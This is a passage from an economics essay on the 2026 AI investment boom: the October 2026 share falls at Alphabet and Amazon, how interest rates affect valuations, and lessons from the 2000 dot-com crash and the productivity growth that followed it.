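Investors had become nervous by late October. On October 22, the Nasdaq Composite had its steepest one-day fall since June, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). A week later, Alphabet's shares had the worst day in the company's history, dropping almost 13 percent and erasing about $500 billion of market value.

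Alphabet's cloud revenue had just doubled, so a lack of demand for AI computing did not cause the drop. Its total revenue and earnings missed forecasts, and growth in its search business slowed from 17 to 12 percent in one quarter. Chittum reports that investors feared AI was taking business away from Google Search. Amazon fell about 7 percent in late trading on October 29, after reporting weak results outside its cloud business and heavy AI spending. Microsoft, which beat forecasts and still generated cash, had risen about 4 percent the evening before. Investors were distinguishing between companies, which suggests they had not given up on AI altogether.

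In November, Reuters described three worries about overall AI spending. Rising borrowing costs could curb spending that increasingly relies on debt, investors were examining it more closely, and Democratic victories in the midterm elections might lead to tighter rules on building data centers. Goldman thought the election posed only limited risks to AI investment.

A fall in share prices does not prove there was a bubble. Higher interest rates reduce today's value of a company's future profits, even if investors expect the same profits as before. The rack at the start of this section, expected to earn $1.6 million a year, is worth $5.1 million at an interest rate of 10 percent and $4.9 million at 12 percent. Share prices are much more sensitive to interest rates because they depend on profits decades away.

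The companies have not cut back in response. Amazon and Alphabet kept their 2026 spending plans unchanged in October, Meta raised the lower end of its range, and Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

### What happened after 2000

The internet boom of the late 1990s ended in a crash, but the productivity gains continued. The Nasdaq fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Companies cut their spending on computers and communications equipment. Information technology had added 0.81 percentage points to growth in 2000, but then began to reduce it. GDP growth dropped from about 4 percent in 2000 to about 1 percent in 2001, a year that included a short recession.

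Output per hour nevertheless grew about 4 percent a year in 2002 and 2003, faster than during the boom. Some of that growth came from companies cutting staff, which raises output per hour without making anyone better at the job. But the computers, networks and software that companies had bought in the 1990s also still worked, and managers were continuing to learn how to use them. The internet was useful even though investors had paid too much for internet companies. Productivity growth didn't slow until the middle of the decade, several years after the shares collapsed.

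Slok thinks AI could follow the same order. In July 2026 he argued that regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing procedures would delay the gains outside the technology sector, and that share prices may fall before those gains arrive, according to Fortune (2026). The productivity figures cannot show whether the spending is a bubble, because investors can pay too much for a technology that works.

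A crash now would affect growth differently than the one in 2000 for two reasons. American factories probably made a larger share of the computers that companies stopped buying in 2001 than of the AI hardware they buy today, so a fall in imports would offset more of the lost investment this time. But the fiber-optic cable laid in the 1990s could serve a new owner for decades, whereas a server bought in 2026 may be obsolete by 2030 or 2032. If the gains from AI take longer than that to arrive, the buildings and power connections will still be useful, but someone will have to pay for new chips.
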